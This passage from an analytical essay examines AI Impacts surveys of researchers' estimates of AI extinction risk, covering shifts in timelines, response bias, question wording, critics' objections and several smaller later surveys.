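The answers also varied widely around the averages. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Even among the 68% of respondents in 2023 who thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

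### Misinformation ahead of runaway machines

AI Impacts also asks respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The table shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
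| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 71% | 69–72% |

In 2024, 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% about an AI that causes a catastrophe. Researchers are therefore much more concerned about what people will do with AI than about machines acting on their own, as were several of Gates's interviewees. Given the small declines in the table, it is hard to claim that researchers became more alarmed about AI in general between 2023 and 2024.

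Respondents rate each scenario separately, so a high rating for deepfakes doesn't require a lower one for extinction. The ratings also mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. Someone could rate misinformation above a machine out of control because misinformation is already happening, even if they thought the machine would be far worse.

### Shorter timelines or better arguments?

AI Impacts defines human-level AI strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' combined forecast for when this would have a 50% chance of happening moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

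The importance researchers attached to Russell's problem rose by 19 points while this date hardly moved. The date then moved 12 years closer in a single year, while the importance fell by four points and the median chance of extinction stayed at 5%. The last survey was the only one in which the date moved closer and the extinction estimate also rose, and both changes were modest.

This does not necessarily contradict Bengio's account, in which a shorter timeline made him alarmed by an argument he already accepted. Most of the extinction questions ask whether a catastrophe will ever happen, not how soon, so Bengio might have given similar answers in 2019 and 2023.

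A shorter timeline would change answers to the version about the next 100 years only for people who had expected human-level AI very late. Someone who moves their forecast from 2060 to 2047 already expected it within that period.

Answers about what to do should be more sensitive to urgency. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 72% by 2024. But most of that rise may have come before ChatGPT, because *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68% wanted this in 2019. Its definition of AI safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so some of the 68% may have been thinking of ordinary software failures.

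In 2024, 34% of researchers said a faster global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Shorter timelines may have made a minority much more worried without changing the typical researcher's view, which would be consistent with how few researchers have publicly changed their minds.

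I think the most plausible reading is that the arguments became respectable before 2022, and new systems then led a minority of researchers to treat them as urgent. The surveys are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because AI Impacts doesn't follow the same people from one survey to the next.

The dates also depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked other respondents in 2024 when every occupation would be fully automatable, the even-chance date was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap between them is about three times as large as the change in the first date since 2016.

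AI Impacts also has to turn individual answers into one date. Each person gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. A change over time is more trustworthy than any single date if the analysts use the same method each year.

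### Who answers

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 didn't take part. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Results can vary greatly depending on who answers. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question, compared with 16.2% among researchers surveyed in 2023.

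In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace argues that a large bias of this kind is unlikely. Her team writes individually to every author whose address it can find, pays them, and describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished, so few left in disgust when extinction came up. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

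A rough calculation supports her. Even if authors who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the 51% found in 2024 would still correspond to about 34% of everyone invited.

Bias matters more for small changes. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, and a slightly different mix of respondents could have raised the median from 5% to 10% even if nobody changed their mind.

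Other biases may work in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at conferences. In Field's interviews, laboratory staff were more inclined than academics to expect automated research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In 2023, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who responded gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

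### Do the questions plant the idea?

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey emphasized baseless speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He said the scenarios were also unclear about what the AI could do and when. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that human-level AI will be built, which meant almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

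Other critics pointed to funding from organizations linked to effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people who get fewer emails were more likely to reply.

Grace answered that a survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though other surveys can ask about other things. She noted that she had written a long piece of counterarguments to the case for extinction. In the *FAQ* she added that AI Impacts finds it easy to raise money for this work, so it has little reason to please funders. She also wrote that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

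Her evidence about people who had hardly thought about the subject is less helpful here. It shows that the 5% didn't come from people already strongly worried about AI, but if the question itself suggested the idea, people with no settled view would be the most likely to pick a small round number. Comparing the half that rated everyday risks first with the other half would be a better test.

Wording can drastically change people's estimates. Grace cites an experiment that showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. She replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar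 to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

Open questions avoid suggesting an answer. Portfolio describes a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The study had problems, including a response rate that Grace puts at 4%. A researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still worry mainly about deepfakes, but the 3% is a better guide to what most researchers are thinking about.

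Grace lists another problem with the word "extinction" among the survey's limitations. Her question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in about outcomes other than everyone dying, so headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction overstate what the researchers said. Grace told New Scientist, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. Most of the criticism does not undermine this modest claim.

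The headlines may also influence later answers. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first version of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Researchers who had read that their colleagues gave 5% may also have started from that figure.

### Asking for reasons

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents nevertheless thought the main risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and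 catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is probably the same survey and says that more than half wanted to slow or stop such development.

These answers are more recent than AI Impacts', but with 103 people the 40% could easily be off by ten points, and the question differs from the one about pace. The survey suggests that researchers can take self-improving AI seriously and still see people as the main source of danger. In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues similarly heard most often about the concentration of power and companies moving ahead quickly in secret.

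The second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts, not all of them AI researchers. For 18 of 24 areas of risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more. But the definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction.

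None of these studies asked researchers what had changed their minds. AI Impacts already asks a random subset of respondents open questions about their answers, so it could add one about what, if anything, had changed their estimate since the year before. It also contacts authors individually, so it could invite some of the same people again and check whether their estimates had changed in the way they remembered.
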